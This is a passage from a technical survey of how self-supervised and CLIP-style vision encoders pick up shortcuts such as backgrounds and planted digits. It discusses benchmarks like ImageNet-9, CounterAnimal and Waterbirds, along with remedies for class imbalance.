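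DINOv2-B succeeded on 61.1% of pairs (44 of 72), compared with 23.6% for a supervised transformer and 16.7% for a ResNet-50. The best networks scored close to human level. Training on repainted images, which substantially raises shape bias, had little or no effect on this score. When Doshi and colleagues restricted the attention in DINOv2's middle layers to neighbouring patches, its score collapsed, which is direct evidence that it uses long-range information. DINOv2 also learned from far more images than the supervised transformer, so the comparison does not show that training without labels caused its higher score.

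The evidence on DINOv3, released in 2025, is less direct. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well encoders identify the parts of an object from a new viewpoint. DINOv3 did best, followed by DINOv2 and DINO. Features that stay stable across viewpoints should help a model recognise shape, but the test did not compare reliance on shape with reliance on texture.

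### ImageNet-9 and the background

Across 86 networks, the anagram score correlated strongly (0.76) with reliance on the object rather than the background, while shape bias correlated only weakly (0.32). The background measurements came from ImageNet-9, the benchmark on which swapping backgrounds improved MoCo-v2's results. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9 with 450 test images for each category, such as dogs or vehicles.

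Pasting an object onto another background makes it harder to recognise, even when the new background suits it. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of objects pasted onto another background from their own category, and 76.3% of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The background gap compares only the two pasted versions, because the 19.9-point drop from the originals to random backgrounds would exaggerate the effect of the background. The gap was 6.0 points for this network and 14.3 points for a ResNet-50 trained on just the nine categories. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the number of categories or the amount of data explained this difference, and found no evidence for either.

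In other versions of the benchmark, networks trained on backgrounds alone were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain plenty of information about the category. For 87.5% of objects, the team found at least one background that made a network name the background's category instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because the team searched for the most damaging background. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds by 22.3 percentage points but lowered it on the original photographs, where the background had been helping.

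*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) compared self-supervised and supervised encoders on ImageNet-9 without adding a classifier. It clustered their representations and measured how well the clusters matched the nine categories. When only the background was visible, supervised encoders produced the better clusters, so their representations held more usable information about the background. Yet self-supervised encoders had a background gap nearly twice as large, meaning that their clusters worsened more when the background changed. DINO was an exception with a small gap, perhaps because its attention tends to settle on the main object. A masked autoencoder also had a small gap, but only because its clusters were poor to begin with.

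Newer classifiers have the same problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds whose original objects they had removed. They ranked the pairs by how different the classes of the pasted and original objects were, as measured with a set of trained networks. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar pairs, and it fell for all 35 models they tested. Nature scenes caused most of the drop. With some backgrounds, more often indoor or other human settings, accuracy rose as the classes became less similar.

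Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one vision transformer and found that, in some of its errors, many individual patches indicated the right object. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. They measured this gain on the images they had used to develop the method, so it may be smaller on other images. Still, it suggests that the network sometimes failed to use evidence it had.

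Measuring the harm from a spurious correlation requires training a classifier on data where the correlation holds and testing it on data where it doesn't. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) includes a test with only one training image per class. It uses Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds whose backgrounds change between training and test. A classifier trained on DINOv2 features from one random image of each breed reached 68.1% accuracy. With MoCo v3 features, accuracy was 31.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

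Without accuracies for each group, the same paper's average scores on Waterbirds do not show how far the MoCo v3 and DINOv2 classifiers relied on the background. With one synthetic training image per class, MoCo v3 scored 77.8%, with no variation between runs. Calling every bird a landbird would give the same score, because 4,510 of the 5,794 standard test images show landbirds. DINOv2 scored only a little higher, at 82.1%.

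### Objects recalled from their backgrounds

A background can also give away the object because the encoder has memorised a particular photograph. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) describes a test for this:

1. Take a photograph from the encoder's training set and crop out a piece of background that does not show the object.
2. Encode the crop and find the labelled images with the most similar representations.
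3. Guess that the object belongs to the most common class among them, with more confidence the more they agree.

With some self-supervised encoders, including VICReg, it is possible to identify the object missing from a photograph using only the background. A correct guess does not prove memorisation, since any encoder that has learned the usual correlation will link water to waterbirds. Measuring memorisation requires repeating the test with an encoder that was not trained on the photograph and counting only the extra accuracy of the encoder that was.

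Random cropping may encourage this kind of memory, since one view can show the object and its match only the background. Most of the tests used the output of a small extra network that researchers normally discard after training, so the representation they keep may reveal less. Unlike a shortcut, this memory ties an object to one photograph, and a new picture with a similar background need not trigger it. It therefore probably threatens the privacy of the training images more than accuracy on new ones.

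## Contrastive training on images and captions

CLIP learns from photographs paired with captions instead of from two altered views of one photograph. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both output vectors of the same length. An InfoNCE loss trains them to match each photograph in a batch to its caption and each caption to its photograph. To classify a new image, one writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. This is called *zero-shot classification* because it needs no labelled examples.

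Using a caption as the second view removes some shortcuts but leaves others. Captions do not record colour fringes or the exact mix of colours in a photograph, so the model can no longer use these to match the pair. But training does not reward the image encoder for keeping details that captions leave out, unless those details help to predict the words, as a background can. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, then water helps to match them to the caption "a waterbird", even though the caption does not mention the water.

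### Several captions of one image

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, give the example of a photograph with two captions. Caption A mentions a couple of boats and a red car, and caption B mentions a couple of boats and a car on a street. They define the relevant information in the image $x$ as everything that either caption describes:

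$$R=I(x;c_A;c_B)+I(x;c_A\mid c_B)+I(x;c_B\mid c_A).$$

Here $I$ measures shared information. The first term covers the boats and the car, the second covers the colour red, and the third covers the street. Anything else in the picture, such as the clouds, counts as irrelevant.

The other photographs in the batch determine how much of this the encoder needs. If no other photograph shows boats and a car, recognizing those is enough to match both captions. Suppose instead that one other photograph in the batch shows boats and a car, but its car is blue and stands on a beach. The table gives the chance of picking the right photograph for each caption, and the average loss at a very low temperature.

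| What the image encoder records | Caption A | Caption B | Average loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boats and car | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Boats, car and colour | 100% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Boats, car, colour and place | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If red cars nearly always stood on streets in the training data, colour would be enough to match caption B as well. The text encoder could learn to place "street" close to images of red cars, and training would then do little to make the image encoder record the street.

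Bleeker and colleagues go further with a theorem that InfoNCE never learns all of $R$ when captions differ. Their argument assumes that each training step removes everything from the image representation that the current caption doesn't mention, so the encoder would lose the street whenever it trains on caption A. As they acknowledge, the loss does not push the encoder to discard information, and in the example above an encoder trained on both captions does best by keeping both details. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning that InfoNCE may fail to learn all of $R$ than as proof that it always fails.

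### A number planted in image and caption

Bleeker and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence. They gave each photograph a unique number, pasted it across the top as handwritten digits, and added the same digits to the end of its captions. They used Flickr30k and COCO, two collections with five captions per image. On each, they fine-tuned CLIP and trained VSE++, a smaller image-text model, from scratch. They scored the models by adding up the percentages of searches that placed a correct match in the top 1, 5 and 10 results, both when searching for captions with an image and for images with a caption, so the maximum score is 600.

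Both models scored perfectly when the numbers were present at test time, but without them CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning and VSE++ scored close to chance. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the mere presence of digits does not explain the drop. When the team drew the numbers at random from a limited range, a wider range did more harm, much as extra random bits had in SimCLR.

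They then tried two remedies. The first, latent target decoding (LTD), trains the caption's representation to predict the vector that a separate, pretrained language model produces for the same caption. The second, implicit feature modification (IFM), makes matches harder to tell from negatives. All scores in the table come from tests without the numbers.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers + LTD | With numbers + IFM |
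|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

IFM helped CLIP, which already had useful features when fine-tuning began, but not VSE++, which had none. IFM's results were also mixed in image-only training. LTD helped both models, much as adding reconstruction had helped image-only models. Neither method came close to undoing the damage on COCO.

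Ordinary captions do not contain serial numbers, but writing in the picture is probably the nearest natural equivalent, and it misleads CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) traced CLIP's confident predictions to internal components and found over 220 failures, with causes including writing in images, ambiguous words such as "crane", and spurious visual correlations. CLIP resisted the spurious correlations better than linear classifiers did, but handled writing and ambiguity significantly worse.

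### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for shortcuts that CLIP had picked up from ordinary web data. Most existing tests target the habits of classifiers trained on ImageNet, so a good score on them may say little about CLIP. The team built a new test set, CounterAnimal, as follows:

1. Collect 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
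2. Remove unclear or mislabelled pictures by hand, and label the background of the rest as water, grass, snow, sky and so on.
3. Classify the photographs with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names.
4. Keep the animals whose accuracy varies by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy forms the "easy" group and the one with the lowest forms the "hard" group.

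The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls the easy group "common" and the hard group "counter", but Wang and colleagues chose the easy and hard backgrounds by accuracy, not frequency. They checked frequency afterwards by searching LAION-5B, a related collection of web images. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list.

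The CLIP model used to choose the groups recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Its average drop over all the animals was 30.2 points, but this is exaggerated because the same model was used to choose the groups. The table therefore shows the drops for other CLIP models, which are a fairer measure. They are given in percentage points for two sizes of image encoder and five training collections, the last two of which are heavily filtered for quality.

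| Image encoder | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | OpenAI's data | DataComp-1B | DFN-2B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

Larger encoders had smaller drops, and the largest one trained on LAION-2B lost 10.6 points. Increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images helped much less than better filtering did, at least for the larger encoder. Models with smaller drops were usually more accurate overall, but Wang and colleagues report that the pattern remains after they adjust for overall accuracy.

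### Groups chosen by CLIP's own mistakes

Surprisingly, ImageNet classifiers had smaller drops than CLIP models. However, CLIP's mistakes defined the hard group, so the comparison favours models that make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table compares the drops, in points, of CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data with those of ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture.

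| Architecture | Groups chosen by CLIP: CLIP | Groups chosen by CLIP: ImageNet | Groups chosen by ImageNet model: CLIP | Groups chosen by ImageNet model: ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

CounterAnimal shows that CLIP models share weaknesses that ImageNet classifiers have to a lesser degree, since the hard group was also difficult for CLIP models that were not used to select it. Because the ranking reverses, CounterAnimal does not show that ImageNet classifiers are more robust in general.

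The background may account for only part of the drop. Birds in trees may also be smaller, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut each animal out, put it on plain grey and enlarged it. If the background were the only cause, the gap should have vanished, but for a CLIP ViT-L/14 it fell only from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

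Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found an even smaller role for the background. Their method groups similar patches of an image, blocks CLIP's attention to one group at a time, and measures how much the image's similarity to the predicted caption falls. If the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the animal, they count the mistake as background-driven. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of these mistakes were background-driven. Background-driven mistakes therefore rose from about 2.0% of all easy photographs to 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap in error rates.

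That estimate is probably too low. CLIP might use a big cat's coat and still choose "cheetah" over "jaguar" because of the grass, and the method could count this as a mistake about the animal. The masking estimate is probably too high, since cropping and enlarging the animal may also correct errors unrelated to the background. Both results suggest that the full drop overstates how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. The benchmark remains in use, for example in *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering image representations.

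### The case for language supervision

CLIP's zero-shot classifiers hold up unusually well on many altered versions of ImageNet. Close copies of the test images in the training data explain only a small part of this performance. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the most similar images from the training set, and the largest loss on any of six test sets was 11.08% of the original accuracy.

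Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that the loss and the captions help in two ways. First, a supervised classifier can usually recognise a cow image from the grass alone, but CLIP, like other encoders trained without labels, must also tell images of the same class apart. Cows vary in shape and colour, while grass looks much the same everywhere, so detailed captions push the encoder to learn about the cows.

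Captions can also teach the model about one class from images of another. If every training picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a supervised classifier may treat the leaves as part of what makes a tree. A model trained on captions can avoid this mistake by learning from a picture of a wolf in front of a bare tree, provided the caption mentions the tree.

Their proof for the first mechanism uses linear encoders and two features. The label $y$ is 1 for a cow and −1 for another animal. The animal feature $z_{\text{animal}}$ equals $y$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The background feature $z_{\text{background}}$ is close to $b$ for grass and $-b$ for anything else, and in training nearly every cow, and nearly no other animal, stands on grass. Training weights each pair of image and caption features by how strongly the two vary together in the data. If the prompt for "cow" says nothing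 about the background, an image's score is approximately

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{animal}}+b\,z_{\text{background}},$$

and the model answers "cow" when this is positive. More variation among the animals therefore gives the animal feature more weight. For $\sigma^2=1$, ignoring noise in the background, the error rates are:

| Strength of background, $b$ | Errors on cows on grass | Errors on cows elsewhere |
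|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 84% |

Xue and colleagues assume a background strength of $b=1$. At that strength, standard supervised training would rely mostly on the grass, so CLIP's 31% is an improvement. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same model to prove that CLIP fails, but they assume a background strength of at least 1.5 in this example. The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how prominent backgrounds are relative to objects. Neither paper establishes which assumption fits real photographs.

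Captions also have to be detailed. Xue and colleagues prove that the advantage disappears if captions are merely class labels. This helps to explain a seemingly conflicting experiment by Wang and colleagues, who placed nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds and gave each kind its own background colour in 80% of the training images. Before fine-tuning, a CLIP ViT-B/16 correctly classified 71.2% of images with changed background colours. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss cut this to 21.0% when captions named only the object and 1.7% when they also named the colour, compared with 1.3% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The captions followed a fixed template and did not describe how objects of the same kind differ, so the first mechanism could have little effect.

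Training on a wider range of image styles also helped CLIP handle unfamiliar ones, such as sketches, in controlled training runs from *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). But when the training data included sketches of only some classes, CLIP could do worse on sketches of the remaining classes than if it had seen no sketches at all. The model may have learned to link the sketch style to the classes it saw as sketches.

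Whatever its cause, the advantage depends on how one uses the encoder. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted images by how strongly they showed the usual spurious features, then measured accuracy on the atypical images relative to the accuracy predicted from the typical ones. CLIP's score on this measure fell significantly when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet replaced the text prompts, even though the image encoder stayed the same.

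### Remedies that do not require naming the shortcut

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, found the same danger in scores for individual groups. They kept CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder fixed and compared zero-shot prompts with two small trained additions, a linear probe and an *adapter*. The adapter is a two-layer network that transforms the image's representation before it is compared with the prompts. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

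| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot prompts | 36.6% (92.2%) | 74.0% (81.9%) |
| Linear probe | 7.9% (93.5%) | 11.9% (94.7%) |
| Adapter, standard training | 60.8% (96.0%) | 36.1% (94.2%) |

The probe raised average accuracy on both datasets but left accuracy very low on the smallest groups. Zero-shot scores also vary considerably between studies, perhaps because the prompts differ. Rubinstein and colleagues report 72.9% on Waterbirds for a CLIP ResNet-50, twice the figure here. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1% for waterbirds on land, the lowest of the four groups for the OpenAI model it tested.

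Zhang and Ré reasoned that the adapter fails when images of one class lie far apart in the representation, as waterbirds on land and on water may. Their *contrastive adapter* therefore adds a second loss to the one that draws each image towards its class prompt. The second loss pulls together distant images of the same class and pushes apart nearby images of different classes. On nine benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot prompts. The adapter has at most 0.3% as many parameters as CLIP, and training it requires class labels but not group labels or a description of the shortcut. Since CLIP itself stays fixed, the gains mean that its representation already contained much of the information needed to classify the rare groups.

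*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) also aims to improve CLIP's accuracy on rare groups without group annotations. It gives the compute required as one reason to avoid fine-tuning the entire model.

Another option, if the background is known to be the problem, is to classify only the cut-out object. This doesn't require knowing which backgrounds mislead. Rubinstein and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of a CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0% this way, with no training. But they used the correct label to help choose which cut-out object to classify. Without the label, accuracy was 86.8%, and on ImageNet-9 it fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, below CLIP's score on the whole image.

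### Remedies that use words or attribute labels

If someone can name the shortcut, CLIP's text encoder offers a cheap way to remove it. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) encodes prompts that describe the bias attribute, such as "a photo of a water background", and removes their directions from the class prompts. If the columns of $A$ are the representations of these prompts, then a class prompt $z$ becomes

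$$P_0z=\big(I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top\big)z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As an example, suppose the first coordinate measures the kind of bird and the second measures water. The prompt "waterbird" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "landbird" is at (−0.8, −0.6). A waterbird on land at (0.5, −0.8) has a similarity of 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 to "waterbird" and 0.08 to "landbird", so CLIP gets it wrong. Removing the second coordinate from the prompts changes the similarities to 0.40 and −0.40, and CLIP gets it right.

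A few prompts may describe an attribute poorly, so the method also uses pairs of prompts that should have the same meaning once the attribute is removed, and shrinks the directions in which their embeddings still differ. The method does not change the image encoder, so it cannot restore a feature that the encoder did not encode.

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) learns a correction for bias by adding trainable tokens to the start of text queries about people. A second network is trained to predict a person's gender or race from the similarity scores, while the tokens are trained to make that prediction harder. The usual contrastive loss preserves the match between images and text. The method requires images labelled with the sensitive attribute, so someone has to choose the attribute in advance.

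*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) requires less advance knowledge, since a person need not identify the shortcut beforehand. It uses language both to detect spurious attributes and to counter them, through a contrastive loss during fine-tuning. The shortcut must therefore be something that words can describe, so the method suits a background such as water better than a subtle camera artefact.

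### Newer encoders and multimodal models

Agarwal and colleagues also built a larger test, COVAR, with 33 kinds of object, and used it to test 18 image-text encoders, including SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2. An image-editing model placed each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the edited images than on the original photographs, though the drop ranged from almost nothing for some objects to more than 50 points for others. Some of the drop may come from imperfect editing.

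The table shows results for six of the encoders on the new backgrounds. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors caused by the background.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| LAION-2B ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
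| DataComp-1B ViT-L/14 | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 px | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14, 378 px | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |

SigLIP 2 was far more accurate than OpenAI's older encoder but made almost as many background-driven errors. The larger and smaller LAION-2B encoders made equally many, so the benefit of size seen on CounterAnimal did not appear here. The encoders trained on filtered data did somewhat better, but not consistently, since a smaller DataComp encoder made more background-driven errors than its OpenAI counterpart.

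Making the object smaller hurt performance the most, lowering the best encoder's accuracy from 65.2% to 39.3% and nearly doubling the share of its errors caused by the background, to 30.4%. When less of the object is visible, an encoder has to rely more on the surroundings.

Many multimodal chat models process images with an encoder of this kind, so they may have the same shortcuts. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers per image. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 40.1% on easy photographs to 30.1% on hard ones, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 48.0% to 39.7%. These drops are smaller in percentage points than those of most CLIP models, but LLaVA-1.5 still lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

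*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers a wider range of shortcuts, with 1,364 multiple-choice questions on 124 kinds of spurious correlation. It combines questions about real images that GPT-4o answered wrongly, seemingly because of a spurious correlation, with generated images that have the same correlation. The best of 15 models scored 37.1% in mid-2025, and fine-tuning on generated examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently by teaching the model to consider the whole image. As with CounterAnimal, the test was built from one model's mistakes, so the low scores do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

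*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) argues that aligning a multimodal model's image representations too closely with text introduces bias from statistical patterns in language, which can lead the model to describe things that are not in the picture. To remove this bias, it subtracts the main directions in which text representations vary from the image's representation, with no further training. Unlike projection with chosen prompts, this method does not require anyone to name a shortcut, but it may also remove useful information that lies along the same directions.

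## Imbalanced data and the order in which features are learned

Training data can be imbalanced in two ways. Some classes may be rare, as in a set of wildlife photographs with thousands of sparrows and five eagles. Or some combinations of target and bias attribute may be rare even though each attribute value is common on its own. Corrupted CIFAR-10 has only the second kind. Each object and each type of damage accounts for about a tenth of the images, but at 99.5% alignment only one image in 200 shows an object with damage other than its usual type. CelebA has both kinds, since 15% of its training portraits show blond hair and fewer than 1% show blond men.

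More pictures of eagles would help with the first problem, but not with the second if every new eagle appeared against the same blue sky.

### Rare classes

Self-supervised training handles rare classes better than supervised training does. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks on balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, matched in total number of images. In the most skewed ImageNet version, the most common class was 400 times as frequent as the rarest. In every configuration, MoCo-v2 and SimSiam lost a smaller share of their accuracy to imbalance than supervised networks did, both on the original classes and after fine-tuning for other tasks.

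Their explanation is that labels give a network no reason to learn features that do not separate the common classes, even if those features would help with the rare ones. They prove this for a simple model with two common classes and one rare class:

$$x=\pm e_1-q\tau e_2+\rho\xi\ \text{ (common)},\qquad x=e_2+\rho\xi\ \text{ (rare)}.$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, $q$ is 0 or 1 at random, and $\xi$ is noise. Only $e_1$ separates the common classes, so a supervised network learns $e_1$ and memorises the few rare examples. Self-supervised training also learns $e_2$, because the common images vary along it. But the theorem sets $\tau=d^{1/5}$ and $\rho=d^{-1/5}$, so in 100,000 dimensions the common images vary by 10 along $e_2$, while the classes differ by only 2 along $e_1$ and the noise is 0.1. The useful feature is learned because it is the strongest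 one in the data, so the proof gives no reason to expect the same result when the background is the strongest feature.

Liu and colleagues also tested the explanation on altered CIFAR-10 images. Five common classes had 5,000 images each, with an object of the class on the left and half of a random CIFAR-10 image on the right. Five rare classes had ten images each, with the left side blank and the object on the right. A classifier for the rare classes, trained on 25,000 further images, reached 70.1% accuracy on SimCLR's representation and 44.3% on a supervised network's. The test probably overstates SimCLR's advantage. If the random halves came from all ten classes, about half of the common images also contained an object from a rare class, so those objects were rare only in the labels.

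Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) objected in *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning* that contrastive training, though more robust to imbalance, is not immune to it. They divided classes into thirds by frequency and trained SimCLR on balanced and long-tailed samples of equal size. The table gives linear-probe accuracy. SDCLR is the method they proposed.

| Dataset and labels for the probe | Pretraining | Common classes | Medium | Rare |
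|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100, all labels | SimCLR, balanced data | 46.8% | 46.9% | 46.3% |
| | SimCLR, long-tailed data | 50.1% | 47.8% | 43.4% |
| | SDCLR, long-tailed data | 58.5% | 55.7% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% of labels | SimCLR, balanced data | 77.1% | 74.3% | 71.5% |
| | SimCLR, long-tailed data | 76.1% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| | SDCLR, long-tailed data | 76.6% | 70.0% | 62.8% |

On CIFAR-100, imbalance left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 47.1% against 46.7%, but created an accuracy gap of nearly seven points between common and rare classes. On CIFAR-10 with few labels, imbalance reduced accuracy on the rare classes much more.

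SDCLR, a forerunner of LateTVG, also compares the full encoder with a pruned copy to give rare images more influence on training. It prunes the whole network instead of only the last few layers, and renews the copy before each pass over the data.

With few labels, SDCLR mainly helped rare classes, as Jiang and colleagues intended, adding 8.6 points on the rare CIFAR-10 classes and 0.5 on the common ones. On CIFAR-100 with all labels, it added more than eight points on both common and rare classes. It also raised accuracy on the full, balanced CIFAR-100 from 62.8% to 66.3%, so much of the benefit is unrelated to class frequency.

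Later comparisons are less favourable to SDCLR. *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (2023) beat it on most measures by varying the temperature during training, without the extra memory that the pruned copy needs. In *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (2026), Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues tested both SDCLR and SimCLR on a long-tailed ImageNet subset. SDCLR averaged 15.1% over seven tasks and SimCLR 39.8%. They blame a pruning schedule tuned for larger datasets, but Jiang and colleagues had obtained a small gain with SDCLR on an ImageNet subset of similar size, so the cause may lie elsewhere in the training setup.

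*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why pruning helps a model learn rare features. It analyses a small transformer trained with InfoNCE on inputs made of common and rare features. Neurons learn each feature with a strength roughly proportional to its frequency, so a feature that is a tenth as common is learned about a tenth as strongly. When some features are rare, fewer neurons specialise in a single feature. Pruning removes the weak neurons first, which raises the loss on inputs with rare features and strengthens the updates that favour those features. The analysis does not directly cover a rare combination of two common features, such as a waterbird on land.

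Other recent work changes the data. Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, use unlabelled images from outside the dataset to train a second network that guides the encoder, and report better results than earlier methods on four long-tailed datasets. Laitenberger and colleagues use an image generator to add variants of images from thinly populated regions of the representation. With equal numbers of training updates, this raised the average score of small vision transformers by 2.0 to 2.8 points under SimCLR, MoCo v3 and DINO. Yet class imbalance seems to have done little harm on average. In their comparison, SimCLR scored 31.2% with balanced samples and 31.1% with long-tailed samples of the same expected size. The added images may help mainly by bringing in what the generator learned from its own, much larger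 training set.

### A preference for clusters of equal size

The composition of each batch can matter more than the composition of the dataset. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of drawing batches from ImageNet. One used 960 of the 1,000 classes in every batch, and the other used only eight classes for SimCLR and two for VICReg and MSN (masked Siamese networks). Each image was equally likely to be drawn under both methods. With few classes per batch, ImageNet accuracy fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and 17.7 for both VICReg and MSN. It fell by only 0.1 points for masked autoencoders and 0.8 for data2vec, neither of which compares images across the batch.

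For SimCLR, we would expect this from Robinson and colleagues' result on hard pairs, because hundreds of images in a batch then share a class. Performance on depth estimation barely changed, so the encoders had not become worse at everything.

Assran and colleagues trace the problem to the terms that keep representations spread out. They prove that several of these methods behave like k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into clusters and works best when the clusters are about equally large. For SimCLR the proof needs extra assumptions. MSN shows the preference most directly, because it assigns each view to a set of clusters and minimises

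$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n^+,p_n)-\lambda H(\bar p).$$

The first term is low when the two views of an image get the same assignment. $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the average assignment, which is highest when all clusters are equally full. With two clusters, this entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90/10 split.

An encoder may therefore discard a feature because its values are unevenly distributed. Assran and colleagues showed this by placing digits in the corner of grey CIFAR-10 images, with the most common digit appearing about three times as often as the rarest. With standard training, which favours clusters of equal size, the encoder discarded the digit. When they changed the training to favour cluster sizes that matched the digits' actual distribution, images with the same digit became neighbours in the representation.

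The same preference could favour a shortcut, although they did not test that. In CelebA's training set, 42% of the portraits show men and 15% show blond hair. The entropy is 0.68 for gender and 0.42 for blond hair, so an encoder with room for only one of these features would do better to keep gender.

Changing the preferred distribution can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how well the new distribution suits the data. On iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed collection of plant and animal photographs, using the true class frequencies raised accuracy from 29.1% to 32.1%, and a generic long-tailed distribution raised it to 30.1%. On ImageNet, which is nearly balanced, the generic distribution cut accuracy on the same task from 41.9% to 22.0%. Someone with unlabelled data will seldom know which distribution to choose.

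### Rare combinations and learning speed

The effect that harmed Assran and colleagues' encoders can also be useful. Filling each batch with images that share a background makes the encoder less likely to retain the background. This method, called *conditional sampling*, requires group labels. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for a substitute that doesn't need these labels.

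When SimCLR was trained on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where most cats have frost and most birds have noise, the similarity between the representations of an image's two views rose sooner for bias-aligned images, such as a frosted cat, than for bias-conflicting ones, such as a frosted bird. Supervised networks show a comparable gap in their loss, but SimCLR was trained without labels that could link each corruption to a class.

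Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's tendency to learn easy features first. This can't fully explain it, because frost is just as visible on a bird as on a cat and would work equally well for matching the two views. The rarity of frosted birds probably matters too. An encoder trained on thousands of frosted cats can learn features that stay stable for that combination, but it has far fewer frosted birds to learn from.

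### Sampling slow images more often

Their method, LA-SSL, shows the encoder slow images more often:

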